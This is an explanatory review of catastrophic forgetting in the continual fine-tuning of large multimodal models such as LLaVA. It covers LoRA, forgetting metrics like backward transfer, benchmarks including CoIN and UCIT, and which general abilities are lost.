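# The stability-plasticity trade-off in continual tuning of large multimodal models

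## What does it mean to tune a multimodal model one task after another?

A large multimodal model joins a language model to a vision encoder, which lets it produce text about images. Its developers first train it on broad data. They or others then adapt it to narrower tasks, such as identifying bird species, counting objects or answering questions about medical images. Continual tuning repeats this adaptation for one task after another. The simplest form is sequential fine-tuning, in which each round starts with the weights from the previous round.

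Training a model on a new task tends to damage its existing abilities, and protecting those abilities tends to make it learn the new task less well. Stability is how well a model keeps its earlier abilities during further training, and plasticity is how well it learns the new task. A sharp fall in earlier abilities is called catastrophic forgetting. The problem and most of these terms are decades older than multimodal models.

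### From an image and a question to an answer

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, a model whose design much of the later work on forgetting has kept. LLaVA has three parts. The vision encoder comes from CLIP, an earlier system trained to align images with text. The language model is Vicuna, a text-only chatbot. The projector is a small network that turns the encoder's output into inputs the language model can process; in LLaVA it is a single matrix.

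A model might be given a photograph of a black car in an underground car park and asked what type of vehicle it shows. The vision encoder divides the photograph into a grid and produces a vector, a list of numbers, for each cell. The language model needs vectors of the same width as those it uses for words, so the projector multiplies each image vector by a matrix to give it that width. A tokeniser splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a lookup table supplies a vector for each. The image vectors and text vectors, placed end to end, form one sequence.

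The language model is a stack of identical blocks, and Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) write out what each block computes in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*. Self-attention comes first and lets each position in the sequence gather information from the positions before it. In the example, the position just before the answer can draw on the grid cells that contain the car and on the words of the question. Self-attention uses four matrices: the query, key, value and output projections. A feed-forward network, usually called the MLP, then processes each position separately with three more matrices, the gate, up and down projections. Each block adds its results to a running total. After the last block, an output matrix turns the total into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends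 it to the sequence and runs again until it produces a stop marker.

Any of these matrices can change during tuning, and which ones do considerably affects how much the model forgets. Liu and colleagues trained their model in two stages. They first trained only the projector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then the projector and the language model together, on 158,000 examples of instructions with answers. They kept the vision encoder frozen throughout.

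### What fine-tuning changes

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce given answers token by token. Write $x$ for an image with its question, $a_1,\dots,a_n$ for the tokens of the reference answer, $\theta$ for the weights, $p_\theta$ for the probabilities the model assigns and $|\mathcal{D}|$ for the number of examples in the dataset. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, use the standard loss, which one can write as

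$$\mathcal{L}(\theta;\mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,a)\in\mathcal{D}}\;\sum_{j=1}^{n} -\log p_\theta\!\left(a_j \mid x,\, a_1,\dots,a_{j-1}\right).$$

The formula takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each token of the reference answer, given the image, the question and the earlier tokens of the reference. It adds these up over the answer and averages over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. A token assigned a probability of 0.9 contributes about 0.1, while one assigned 0.01 contributes about 4.6. Training changes the weights in small steps in the direction that lowers the loss. Only the answer tokens of examples in $\mathcal{D}$ count, so if $\mathcal{D}$ contains only counting questions, the loss has no term for captions, medical images or anything else the model could handle before.

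Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. This is flexible and expensive, since each tuned version is a complete new copy of the model. The common alternative is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed for language models. It leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and learns an addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

$W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ is small. The product $BA$ has the same shape as $W_0$ but takes only $r(d+k)$ numbers to specify. A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 addition to it holds $16 \times (4096 + 4096)$, or about 131,000, which is less than one per cent as many. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two of the attention matrices in each block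 and cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

$B$ starts at zero, so tuning begins from exactly the original model. Afterwards one can merge $BA$ into $W_0$, or subtract it again and add another task's update instead. LoRA therefore never destroys the original weights. The tuned model can still forget, because it computes its answers with $W_0 + BA$, and a small number of trainable parameters can change those answers a great deal. If the same $A$ and $B$ are then trained on a second task, they can lose what they learned from the first, just as any other weights can.

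Research on forgetting often uses the KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$, to measure how far a probability distribution $Q$ is from another distribution $P$. The divergence is zero when the two agree on every outcome $y$, and it grows as $Q$ gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under $P$. The two distributions are usually the model's next-token probabilities before and after tuning.

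### The aim as a constrained problem

Suppose now that tasks arrive in order, with datasets $\mathcal{D}_1, \mathcal{D}_2$ and so on, and that $\theta^i$ stands for the weights just after training on task $i$. Lai and colleagues state the goal at task $t$ as

$$\theta^{t} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_i) \le \mathcal{L}(\theta^{i};\mathcal{D}_i) \;\text{ for every } i < t.$$

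The goal is to make the loss on the new task as small as possible without letting the loss on any earlier task rise above its level when the model finished learning that task. Because the condition is an inequality, old tasks can also improve. The usual setting adds two restrictions. Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) specify in their survey, *Continual Learning for Generative AI*, that only the data for task $t$ is available during training on that task, and that at test time the model faces questions from all tasks so far, without labels showing which task each question belongs to.

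The first restriction makes the problem difficult because nobody can compute the loss on a dataset that is no longer available. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced an early version of the same constraint and relaxed the restriction slightly by keeping a small store of examples from each earlier task. Before every update, the method computes, for each earlier task, the direction to move the weights to lower the loss on its stored examples. If the planned update points against one of these directions, it would probably raise the loss on that task, so the method replaces it with the nearest update that conflicts with none of them.

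Their tests used small networks and images of handwritten digits, rotated by a different angle for each of twenty tasks. A network trained on the tasks in order, with five passes over each and no protection against forgetting, averaged 43% accuracy across all twenty. The same network reached 89% when trained on examples from all tasks shuffled together, and the constrained method also reached 89% while taking the tasks in order. So the network could learn all twenty tasks, and the low figure came from the order of the data. This is why joint training, on all tasks at once, is the usual reference point for sequential methods.

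The formulation omits the wide range of abilities that a large multimodal model already has from its original training, because the constraints cover only tasks 1 to $t-1$. A model could meet every constraint and still get worse at describing photographs. Zhu and colleagues therefore track eight benchmarks that are not among their training tasks, and Lai and colleagues also test general benchmarks after the last task.

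### An old dilemma

In *Adaptive resonance theory*, Grossberg (2013) recalls coining the term "stability-plasticity dilemma" in 1980 for the problem of how a brain can learn quickly without losing what it knows. He gives the example of people learning a new friend's face without suddenly forgetting the faces of their family.

Artificial neural networks of the 1980s failed at much simpler tasks. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the standard demonstration, which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published in 1989. They trained a small network on the seventeen single-digit sums that include a one until it answered them all correctly, then trained it on the seventeen that include a two. Accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn two conflicting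 lists in succession also forget some of the first, but gradually. McCloskey and Cohen called the network's forgetting "catastrophic interference" to distinguish it from this ordinary kind.

In *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, Ratcliff (1990) found the same rapid loss in models of how people recognise items they have studied. French attributes the effect to the shared weights that also allow such networks to generalise, because new training has to change the same weights that store the old answers.

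French reports that Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington, working with highly regular material, eliminated the interference by first training the network on a random sample from the same domain. Large multimodal models still forget under ordinary supervised fine-tuning, even though they have already been trained on enormous samples of text and images. Lai and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on seven visual question-answering tasks in turn. Its accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell from 95.2% after training on that task to 76.1% at the end of the sequence. This loss is much smaller than the one in the addition experiment, but it is still serious for anyone who relies on the model for science questions.

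### The two extremes

Forgetting is easy to prevent by freezing the model's weights. A frozen model satisfies the constrained problem above at every step, since no old loss can rise, but it learns nothing. At the other extreme, a model that minimises the new loss with no constraint learns the new task but overwrites any earlier learning that conflicts with it. A measure of retention is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of learning, because a method that forgets little may also have learned little.

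Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, argue that researchers had been studying the two ends of the trade-off, catastrophic forgetting and entrenchment, as separate fields. In entrenchment, what a network learns early becomes so fixed that it learns later items less well. Psychologists know a similar effect in people, who process words learned in early childhood faster and more accurately than words learned later. Entrenchment occurred in older networks because the size of each weight change depended on the slope of a curve that flattens as a unit's output nears 0 or 1, so well-trained units almost stopped learning. In the simulations that Mermillod and colleagues describe, adding a constant of 0.1 to that slope removed the advantage of early items. With the constant at zero, the advantage returned, and later training also did much less damage to the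 early items.

Modern models are tuned with other settings that have an effect comparable to adjusting this curve, such as the size of each training step, the number of weights allowed to change and the strength of any penalty on change. Smaller steps, fewer trainable weights or a stronger penalty usually make a model more stable but somewhat less plastic. A method counts as progress only if it achieves a better trade-off than adjusting these settings does.

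### Why not train on everything again?

Joint training would avoid the difficulty and is hard to argue against where it is affordable. Zhu and colleagues say that training a new large multimodal model can cost millions of dollars, take weeks and emit hundreds of tons of carbon dioxide. *MLLM-CL* (2025), a benchmark with tasks from fields such as remote sensing, medicine, driving and finance, also starts from the premise that retraining for each change is expensive and inefficient. A cheaper form of joint training keeps the original model and retrains it only on the data from all the tuning tasks so far. Guo and colleagues object that storing all this data is expensive and that privacy often rules it out. For example, consent to use hospital images for one purpose may not extend to keeping them for later rounds. A company that downloads an open model usually receives the weights without the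 training data, so it could not repeat the original training whatever its budget.

It is debatable how common this predicament is. Han, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *FIRE* that most foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on) train on datasets that keep growing, and that the past data remains available. For the developers of these models, the greater concern is loss of plasticity, meaning that after long training a network may adapt poorly to new data even when it can still train on the old data. The strict setting, in which earlier data is no longer available, better describes the situation of people who tune a finished model for their own purposes. Much of the research on multimodal models assumes this strict setting.

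Nobody can check the constraint directly without the old data, so the classical remedies use substitutes for it. Guo and colleagues sort these remedies into three families. Regularisation adds a penalty or limit that keeps the weights, or the model's outputs, close to what they were before the new task. Replay mixes stored or generated examples of earlier data into the new training set. Parameter isolation freezes the old weights and gives each task its own small set, so the system has to work out which set to use for each question.

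## How are learning and forgetting measured?

Researchers can keep test questions for every task even when they don't let the model train on old data again. After each round of tuning, they retest the model on all of these questions. The scores form a table, and nearly every published measure of learning and forgetting is an average over part of it.

### The accuracy table

$A_{j,i}$ is the score on task $i$ after training on task $j$. In a table of these scores, each row is a round of training and each column is a task. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran eight methods under common settings and published the complete tables in *MCITlib*. The table below is theirs for the simplest method, sequential fine-tuning with LoRA. The model is LLaVA-1.5-7B, a successor to LLaVA, and the tasks are the six image datasets of the UCIT benchmark. The top row, $A_{0,i}$, gives the scores before any tuning.

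| Last task trained | ImageNet-R | ArxivQA | VizWiz | IconQA | CLEVR-Math | Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.27 | 53.73 | 38.39 | 19.20 | 20.63 | 41.88 |
| 1. ImageNet-R | 92.00 | | | | | |
| 2. ArxivQA | 90.63 | 91.03 | | | | |
| 3. VizWiz | 74.00 | 91.40 | 61.90 | | | |
| 4. IconQA | 72.73 | 78.53 | 53.03 | 79.87 | | |
| 5. CLEVR-Math | 68.97 | 77.60 | 49.43 | 67.67 | 78.33 | |
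| 6. Flickr30k | 58.03 | 77.63 | 44.39 | 67.40 | 61.77 | 58.22 |

Each column follows one task through the sequence. ImageNet-R stands at 92.00 just after its own training, drops to 74.00 after the third task and ends at 58.03. The diagonal holds every task's score just after the model learned it, so its average measures plasticity. The bottom row holds the scores at the end. With $T$ tasks, the two averages are

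$$\text{MFT}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}A_{i,i},\qquad \text{MFN}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}A_{T,i}.$$

The abbreviations stand for mean fine-tune accuracy and mean final accuracy. Here they come to 76.89 and 61.24. Backward transfer is the average change between the two points:

$$\text{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(A_{T,i}-A_{i,i}\right).$$

The sum leaves out the last task because no later training could have damaged it. The other five changes add up to −93.91 points, which gives a backward transfer of −18.78. The three quantities obey an identity that *Monarch-MoE* (2026) writes out:

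$$\text{MFN}=\text{MFT}+\frac{T-1}{T}\,\text{BWT}.$$

A method can therefore raise final accuracy by learning more or by forgetting less, but improving one can worsen the other. *Monarch-MoE* proposes a new adapter structure and uses the identity to explain its results against DISCO, an earlier method that stores separate LoRA parameters for each task. On the five-domain sequence of MLLM-CL, less forgetting added about 4.13 points to final accuracy, which outweighed a 0.89-point drop in learning. On UCIT, less forgetting added 5.23 points, but learning dropped by 7.30, so final accuracy fell.

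Methods that barely learn can score well on backward transfer. ModalPrompt, which trains short prompt vectors for each task instead of LoRA updates, has a backward transfer of −0.15 on UCIT. But its final score is 52.53, well below plain LoRA's 61.24, because it averaged only 52.65 just after learning each task. In *MCITlib*, Guo and colleagues say such methods "learn less and forget less".

Mean average accuracy uses the rest of the table. It takes $R_j$, the average of row $j$ over the tasks learned so far, and then averages these values over all rows:

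$$\text{MAA}=\frac{R_1+R_2+\dots+R_T}{T},\qquad R_j=\frac{A_{j,1}+\dots+A_{j,j}}{j}.$$

The middle rows matter because a model can collapse and recover before the end, and the bottom row alone would not show it. In *Taming the Implicit*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned a three-billion-parameter model on eight tasks in turn. Under ordinary supervised fine-tuning, average forgetting was 39.4 points after the seventh task, mathematics and logic, and 10.5 points after the eighth, the use of graphical interfaces. The model saw no old data during the eighth task, so it had probably not permanently lost most of the ability that was missing after the seventh.

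### Conventions that differ between papers

Two papers can report different forgetting from identical scores. In *SEFE*, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2025) calculate backward transfer by dividing the summed score changes by $T$, which counts the last task as a change of zero. *MCITlib* refers readers to *SEFE* for the calculation, but its own figures match only when the divisor is $T-1$. Dividing by $T$ would turn the −18.78 above into −15.65. The choice of divisor doesn't affect how methods rank within a paper, but with five tasks, dividing by $T-1$ gives a number a quarter larger in size than dividing by $T$.

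The reference point also varies. Lai and colleagues compare the final score with the best one the model has had on that task since learning it:

$$\text{FM}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big(A_{T,i}-\max_{i\le k\le T}A_{k,i}\Big).$$

In the UCIT table, ArxivQA peaks at 91.40, one round after its own training, so this forgetting measure shows a slightly larger loss than backward transfer does. The forgetting measure can also never be positive, because a task that improves until the end contributes zero, whereas the same improvement raises backward transfer.

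Zhu and colleagues define learning as the average of $A_{i,i}-A_{0,i}$, the gain over the untuned model on each task just after training on it. They also report the net change from the untuned model at the end of the sequence. When a model already does well on some tasks, this gain is a fairer measure of plasticity than the raw diagonal. On UCIT, for example, plain LoRA's 76.89 is a gain of 45.21 points over the untuned model's average of 31.68.

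All of these averages mix different kinds of scores, because some tasks count exact answers and others measure overlap with reference captions. *SEARS* (2026), which proposes another method for continual tuning, therefore compares averages only within a benchmark. Publishing the full table also lets others check the calculations. *Monarch-MoE* recomputed one backward transfer value from the scores behind *MCITlib*'s third version and got −12.03, while the summary table had −12.53.

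### CoIN under two gradings

*CoIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an early public benchmark for continual tuning of large multimodal models, shows how much the results depend on how answers are scored. Chen, Zhu and colleagues combined ten datasets into eight tasks and tuned LLaVA on them in a random order, with LoRA and one pass over each task. The answer is a word or short phrase in most tasks, the letter of an option in ScienceQA, and the coordinates of a box around a described object in the grounding task.

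The first grading method compares each output with the reference answer. A bounding box counts as correct if its overlap with the reference box is more than half of their union. For the second method, Chen and colleagues instructed another language model, Qwen1.5-32B, to ignore the form of the outputs and score their key information from 0 to 10. The table gives both scores on a 100-point scale.

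| Task, in training order | First grading: untuned | Just after learning | End | Second grading: untuned | Just after learning | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 49.91 | 82.45 | 21.26 | 93 | 92 | 82 |
| TextVQA | 2.88 | 49.99 | 28.74 | 83 | 75 | 74 |
| ImageNet | 0.33 | 96.05 | 10.25 | 69 | 97 | 55 |
| GQA | 2.08 | 56.40 | 36.78 | 64 | 72 | 56 |
| VizWiz | 0.90 | 55.45 | 32.45 | 48 | 42 | 47 |
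| Grounding | 0.00 | 31.27 | 0.83 | 35 | 58 | 52 |
| VQAv2 | 0.68 | 62.20 | 42.50 | 64 | 75 | 58 |
| OCR-VQA | 0.17 | 57.08 | 57.08 | 66 | 78 | 78 |
| Average | 7.12 | 61.36 | 28.74 | 65.25 | 73.63 | 62.75 |

Under the first grading, the changes in score from just after each task was learned to the end of training are −61.19, −21.25, −85.80, −19.62, −23.00, −30.44, −19.70 and 0, a total of −261.00. Chen and colleagues divide by eight, which gives a backward transfer of −32.6; dividing by seven would give −37.3. The sequential model averaged 61.36 on the tasks just after learning each one, slightly better than the 57.18 from joint training on all eight. By the end, its average had fallen to 28.74, about half the joint model's.

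Backward transfer is closer to zero under the second grading, at −10.9. For example, when a ScienceQA question asked which colony a map showed, the tuned model answered "New Hampshire" instead of "B", which the first grading marks wrong and the second gives full marks. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model mostly stopped following instructions about answer format and kept most of the underlying knowledge.

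Format does not explain all of the forgetting. Under the second grading, the ImageNet score still falls from 97 to 55, which is below the 69 that the model scored before any tuning. After eight rounds of training, the average over all eight tasks is also slightly below its starting point, at 62.75 compared with 65.25.

It is less clear how much to trust the second grading. Backward transfer was −11.5 when GPT-4 graded the same kind of outputs and −8.1 when AI researchers graded a random sample, so the overall result does not depend on one grader. However, the graders disagree about ImageNet, where the human scores fell only from 98 to 85. Partial credit may explain some of the disagreement. Qwen gave 8 out of 10 to the answer "Car" for a picture of a pickup, although a model that can no longer tell the two apart has lost an ability that ImageNet tests.

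Bounding boxes are a worse problem for grading. When Chen and colleagues ran the tasks in alphabetical order, the final model got no grounding question right under the first grading and scored 94 under the second. A grader that reads only text probably cannot judge coordinates reliably. *SEFE* raises the related objection that, after grounding training, a model may answer a multiple-choice question with a box, which does not show whether it still knows the right option.

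MiniGPT-v2, another open model, had a backward transfer of +6.04 on CoIN, but it learned little. Just after training on ImageNet, it scored 7.25 on that task, compared with LLaVA's 96.05. Its average across tasks, each measured just after training on that task, was 20.2. By the end of the sequence, its average had risen to 26.2, still below LLaVA's. Chen and colleagues suspect that it had too few training examples and steps.

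Training LLaVA on a tenth of the data had a milder version of the same effect. Backward transfer halved in magnitude to −16.2, largely because the average just after learning dropped from 61.4 to 47.1. The final average was about the same, at 30.9 compared with 28.7 on the full data.

### The benchmarks now in use

UCIT responds to a criticism of CoIN. Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HiDe-LLaVA* that LLaVA's training had already covered some of CoIN's datasets. When they reran CoIN on LLaVA-1.5, the untuned model averaged 54.21, and joint training raised the average only to 67.40 and lowered the score on three tasks. If a model continues to perform well on such data, the reason may be that it learned the material before continual tuning began.

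They therefore picked six datasets on which LLaVA did poorly without tuning. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. The questions in ArxivQA are about figures from scientific papers, those in IconQA are about abstract diagrams, and those in CLEVR-Math are about arithmetic with simple rendered scenes. VizWiz-Caption and Flickr30k are captioning datasets. Joint training improves the average by 43.10 points, compared with 13.19 on CoIN, so a model has much more to learn and then potentially forget.

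*MLLM-CL* has two sequences. The first covers remote sensing, medicine, driving, science and finance, in that order, with 23,000 to 60,000 training examples for each. The test questions come from the same datasets as the training questions. Qwen models wrote and checked the finance questions because the existing dataset consisted of Chinese captions, which were awkward to score.

The second sequence trains abilities: reading text in images (OCR), mathematics and logic, visual perception, and the use of graphical interfaces. Its test questions come from different datasets than the training questions, so a model has to learn something more general than the patterns specific to one dataset. For example, the mathematics stage trains on 526,000 examples from two collections and tests on MathVista, a separate benchmark. The drawback is small test sets of 800 to 1,000 questions. At a score of around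 30%, the standard error on 1,000 questions is about 1.5 points, so a gap of a point or two between methods could be chance.

To test abilities outside the training sequence, many studies compare scores on held-out benchmarks before and after tuning. Lai and colleagues use MMMU for university-level questions with images, MMLU-Pro for knowledge and reasoning in text, and POPE for whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture. The average change across benchmarks is a useful summary, but small gains on some can hide a large loss on another.

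In *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tune a model to classify ImageNet photographs, then run held-out tests on four combinations of familiar or unfamiliar images and familiar or unfamiliar questions. One test keeps the classification question but uses images of flowers and cars. Another keeps ImageNet images but asks a new question, such as where the animal lives. This separates losses on new images from losses on new questions.

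### How order, format and a weak start distort the results

The order of tasks affects learning as well as forgetting. In CoIN, LLaVA scored 82.45 on ScienceQA just after training on it when the task came first in the random order, but only 59.98 when it came fifth in alphabetical order. OCR-VQA came last in the random order, so no later task could cause forgetting. In alphabetical order it came fourth, and LLaVA's score on it fell from 62.00 to 37.75 after training on the remaining tasks.

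Overall, the alphabetical order had less forgetting (−25.9) and a higher final average (36.3 compared with 28.7), but a lower mean average accuracy (31.1 compared with 33.0), so which order is better depends on the measure. Results from one sequence are weak evidence for a method, and more careful studies run several. Zhu and colleagues average over three. *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* (2026) tests a default order, its reverse and three random ones, and finds that plain sequential LoRA remains sensitive to the order.

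Answer format can make forgetting look far worse than it is. In *CRAM* (2026), Tang, Xie and colleagues isolated this effect by writing the same ArxivQA questions in four answer formats. When they tuned a model on one format and tested it on the others, its scores fell sharply. Many of the wrong answers had the correct meaning but did not follow the required format. The subject matter had not changed, so lost knowledge is a poor explanation for those errors. The same effect appears in captioning. In *Continual Instruction Tuning for Large Multimodal Models* (2023), a model tuned on captions that mention written words began to describe writing on objects that had none, although its captions were otherwise roughly correct.

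Training on more varied answers removes part of this format effect. In *SEFE*, Chen and colleagues rewrote a fifth of each CoIN task's training examples into other styles, such as yes/no questions or short explanations. Backward transfer for LoRA improved from −28.6 to −20.3, while accuracy just after learning fell from 70.2 to 68.1. The eight-point gain is only a rough estimate of the format effect, since the varied examples may also protect some knowledge directly. Li and colleagues specify the answer format in their prompts, as CoIN's ScienceQA prompts did by asking for a letter, but this helps only if the model still follows the instruction.

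A low starting score can inflate both measured learning and measured forgetting. CoIN began with a LLaVA model that had not been through instruction tuning. The model averaged 7.12 under the first grading and 65.25 under the second, so its answers often had the right content but not the required form. Tuning then raised the first average by 54 points and the second by about 8. Most of the learning CoIN records was therefore learning the required form, and the later loss of that form accounts for much of the recorded forgetting. UCIT may have some of the same problem, because a low score before tuning can result from either unfamiliar material or an unfamiliar answer format.

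On held-out benchmarks, a model that starts with a low score can improve enough during training to hide an earlier loss. *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities* (2026) tracked the model Chameleon on MMBench, a general multiple-choice test, while it learned seven other tasks. Its score fell from 37.63 to 20.70 after a captioning task, then rose to 63.36 by the end. Comparing only the first and last scores would show a gain of almost 26 points and no forgetting.

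A model can also get worse while its accuracy stays level. *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* describes models that still answer correctly but no longer base their answers properly on the image. None of the averages above would show this.

Finally, results for the same baseline can vary widely between papers. For sequential LoRA on UCIT, *MCITlib* reports a final average of 61.24, *HiDe-LLaVA* reports 48.12 and *CRAM* reports 37.90. The first two used the same model and task order, but different LoRA ranks. The 23-point range for this simplest method is larger than most of the improvements that papers report for new methods, so a comparison means little unless the same team ran both methods.

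## Which general abilities are lost?

The accuracy table shows what happens to tasks learned earlier in the sequence, but not to the broad skills the model had before any tuning. Those skills matter to anyone who tunes a general-purpose model for one job and still expects it to name everyday objects, write fluent English and follow instructions. Most studies test only one or two of them, so assessing the overall loss requires combining separate work on recognition, language, reasoning and image generation.

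### Recognising everyday objects

Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of multimodal models as image classifiers in *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They asked each model to name the object in a picture, using a list of allowed labels in the prompt, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the answer matched the correct label. They used handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), similar photographs in a hundred classes (CIFAR-100), and a hundred-class subset of ImageNet (miniImagenet).

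Zhai and colleagues first compared the models with their own vision encoders. CLIP can classify without a language model, by picking the label whose text vector lies closest to the image vector. It scored 95.4% on CIFAR-10, while LLaVA-7B, which uses CLIP as its encoder, scored 56.7%. On miniImagenet the scores were 78.9% and 14.1%. InstructBLIP-7B beat its encoder by five points on CIFAR-10 but trailed far behind it on the other datasets. These shortfalls are better evidence that the language model makes poor use of what the encoder provides than of catastrophic forgetting, which is what Zhai and colleagues call them. LLaVA never scored 95% on CIFAR-10 in the first place, and its encoder did not change.

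Their second experiment tests forgetting directly. They tuned LLaVA on one dataset for three passes and tested it on the other three datasets. In one version they trained only the projector, and in the other they also trained the language model with LoRA. The table gives percentage accuracy after tuning on CIFAR-100.

| Stage of tuning on CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | miniImagenet | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
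| Before tuning | 34.5 | 56.7 | 14.1 | 57.0 |
| Projector only, one pass | 72.9 | 64.5 | 33.9 | 26.2 |
| Projector only, two passes | 76.7 | 52.3 | 30.9 | 28.2 |
| Projector only, three passes | 83.9 | 31.5 | 22.6 | 17.9 |
| Projector and LoRA, one pass | 84.5 | 3.3 | 13.2 | 0.0 |
| Projector and LoRA, three passes | 92.2 | 2.5 | 14.1 | 0.3 |

Training only the projector for one epoch improved the model's accuracy on photographs it had not trained on. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to better alignment between image vectors and words. Further epochs erased the gain on CIFAR-10 and part of the gain on miniImagenet. Accuracy on digits, which look nothing like the training photographs, fell from the first epoch. Training the language model as well gave the best score on the new task and by far the worst on CIFAR-10.

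Many of the wrong answers used labels from the tuning dataset. After training on digits, LLaVA answered a question about an aeroplane with "The airplane is 8." After training on miniImagenet, it called an aeroplane an aircraft carrier. GPT-3.5 marked both answers wrong, although the first names the object. Zhai and colleagues therefore tried a second scoring method, which converts each answer into a text vector and counts the nearest allowed label as the model's choice. This raised the digit-tuned model's score on CIFAR-10 from 7.0% to 62.0%, close to the untuned model's 68.1%. Almost all of the apparent loss in this case therefore came from the form of the answers.

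Other losses remained under the second method. A model tuned with LoRA on CIFAR-10 scored 6.1% on CIFAR-100, down from 44.9% before tuning. Its mistakes were systematic and still depended on the image, but it had stopped using the finer labels. On miniImagenet photographs, it answered "dog" for 95% of French bulldogs and "ship" for 75% of aircraft carriers.

Zhai and colleagues explain the forgetting by "minority collapse", a result that Cong Fang and others proved for classifiers trained on unbalanced data. The last layer of a classifier has a weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$, and it scores the class by multiplying $w_k$ with the vector that represents the image. Suppose that common classes have $n_a$ training examples each and rare classes have $n_b$. In a simplified model, where training can choose the image vectors freely within a size limit, the optimal weights satisfy

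$$w_k - w_{k'} \to 0 \quad\text{as}\quad \frac{n_a}{n_b}\to\infty$$

for any two rare classes $k$ and $k'$. Classes with identical weight vectors always receive identical scores, so the classifier cannot tell them apart. Fine-tuning on new classes leaves the old ones with no examples at all, which makes the ratio infinite. Next-token prediction is a kind of classification too, with the vocabulary as its classes, so words that never appear in the new answers are in the position of rare classes.

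As a check, Zhai and colleagues trained a small image classifier on half the classes of each dataset and then on the other half. Its accuracy on the first half soon dropped to zero, even on images it had trained on. The theory fits this experiment better than it fits LLaVA, because it describes the end point of training and LLaVA made only three passes over its data. It also does not predict the early gain. If classes had collapsed, the model would be unable to tell them apart, yet the digit-tuned model still usually produced the right word for an aeroplane or a truck.

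### Does broad instruction tuning protect a model?

If narrow training makes a model ignore the question, earlier training on a broad range of instructions might help. *Continual Instruction Tuning for Large Multimodal Models* tested this with two versions of one design, BLIP2 and InstructBLIP. Both had learned to match images with text, but InstructBLIP had also been trained jointly on many visual tasks written as instructions. Each was then tuned on Flickr30k captions, VizWiz, TextVQA and GQA, in that order. Forgetting on these tasks averaged 41.9 points for BLIP2 and 23.9 for InstructBLIP.

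The benefit varied by task. The final captioning score was 79.9 for InstructBLIP and 33.4 for BLIP2, but both models ended at about 21 on VizWiz. They also did about equally well on GQA, the last task, so the protection did not impair InstructBLIP's learning of that task. He et al. conjecture that BLIP2 simply fits each dataset in turn because it never learned to follow instructions. InstructBLIP may also have forgotten less because its earlier training included captioning and similar question types from other datasets.

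InstructBLIP's broad abilities still declined. Its average score on the datasets from its joint training fell by 4.9 points after the captioning task alone. By the end of the sequence, forgetting averaged 21.1 points over everything before GQA. He and colleagues kept the language model and the vision encoder frozen, so all of this damage arose in the small network that connects them, and the models could not lose any text-only ability.

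### Language ability after vision is added

LLaVA's recipe trains the language model, which puts its text skills at risk. In *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning*, Srivastava, Harun and colleagues (2024) treated the original text training as the first task and the visual training as the second. They turned nine language models with 160 million to 7 billion parameters into LLaVA-style models and compared their text scores before and after. Four tests measured language understanding, including school science questions and ambiguous pronouns. They measured text generation with a fifth test, Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage.

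Five models became worse at language overall and four improved. The understanding scores rose by 0.15 points on average, while the generation score fell by 5.3. Relative to their starting scores, all nine models did worse on generation than on understanding, though a single benchmark is weak evidence for a claim about generation.

Smaller models tended to lose more, but not consistently. In the Pythia family, the generation loss was 12.0 points at 160 million parameters, 5.0 at one billion and 9.2 at 2.8 billion. The evidence on instruction tuning is also mixed. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia lost 8.1 points on generation, while its instruction-tuned version gained 1.0. The pattern reversed for the 7-billion-parameter models, where plain LLaMA 2 gained 0.4 points and Vicuna, its instruction-tuned relative, lost 2.0. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models forget little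 or nothing, but their figures support this only for Pythia.

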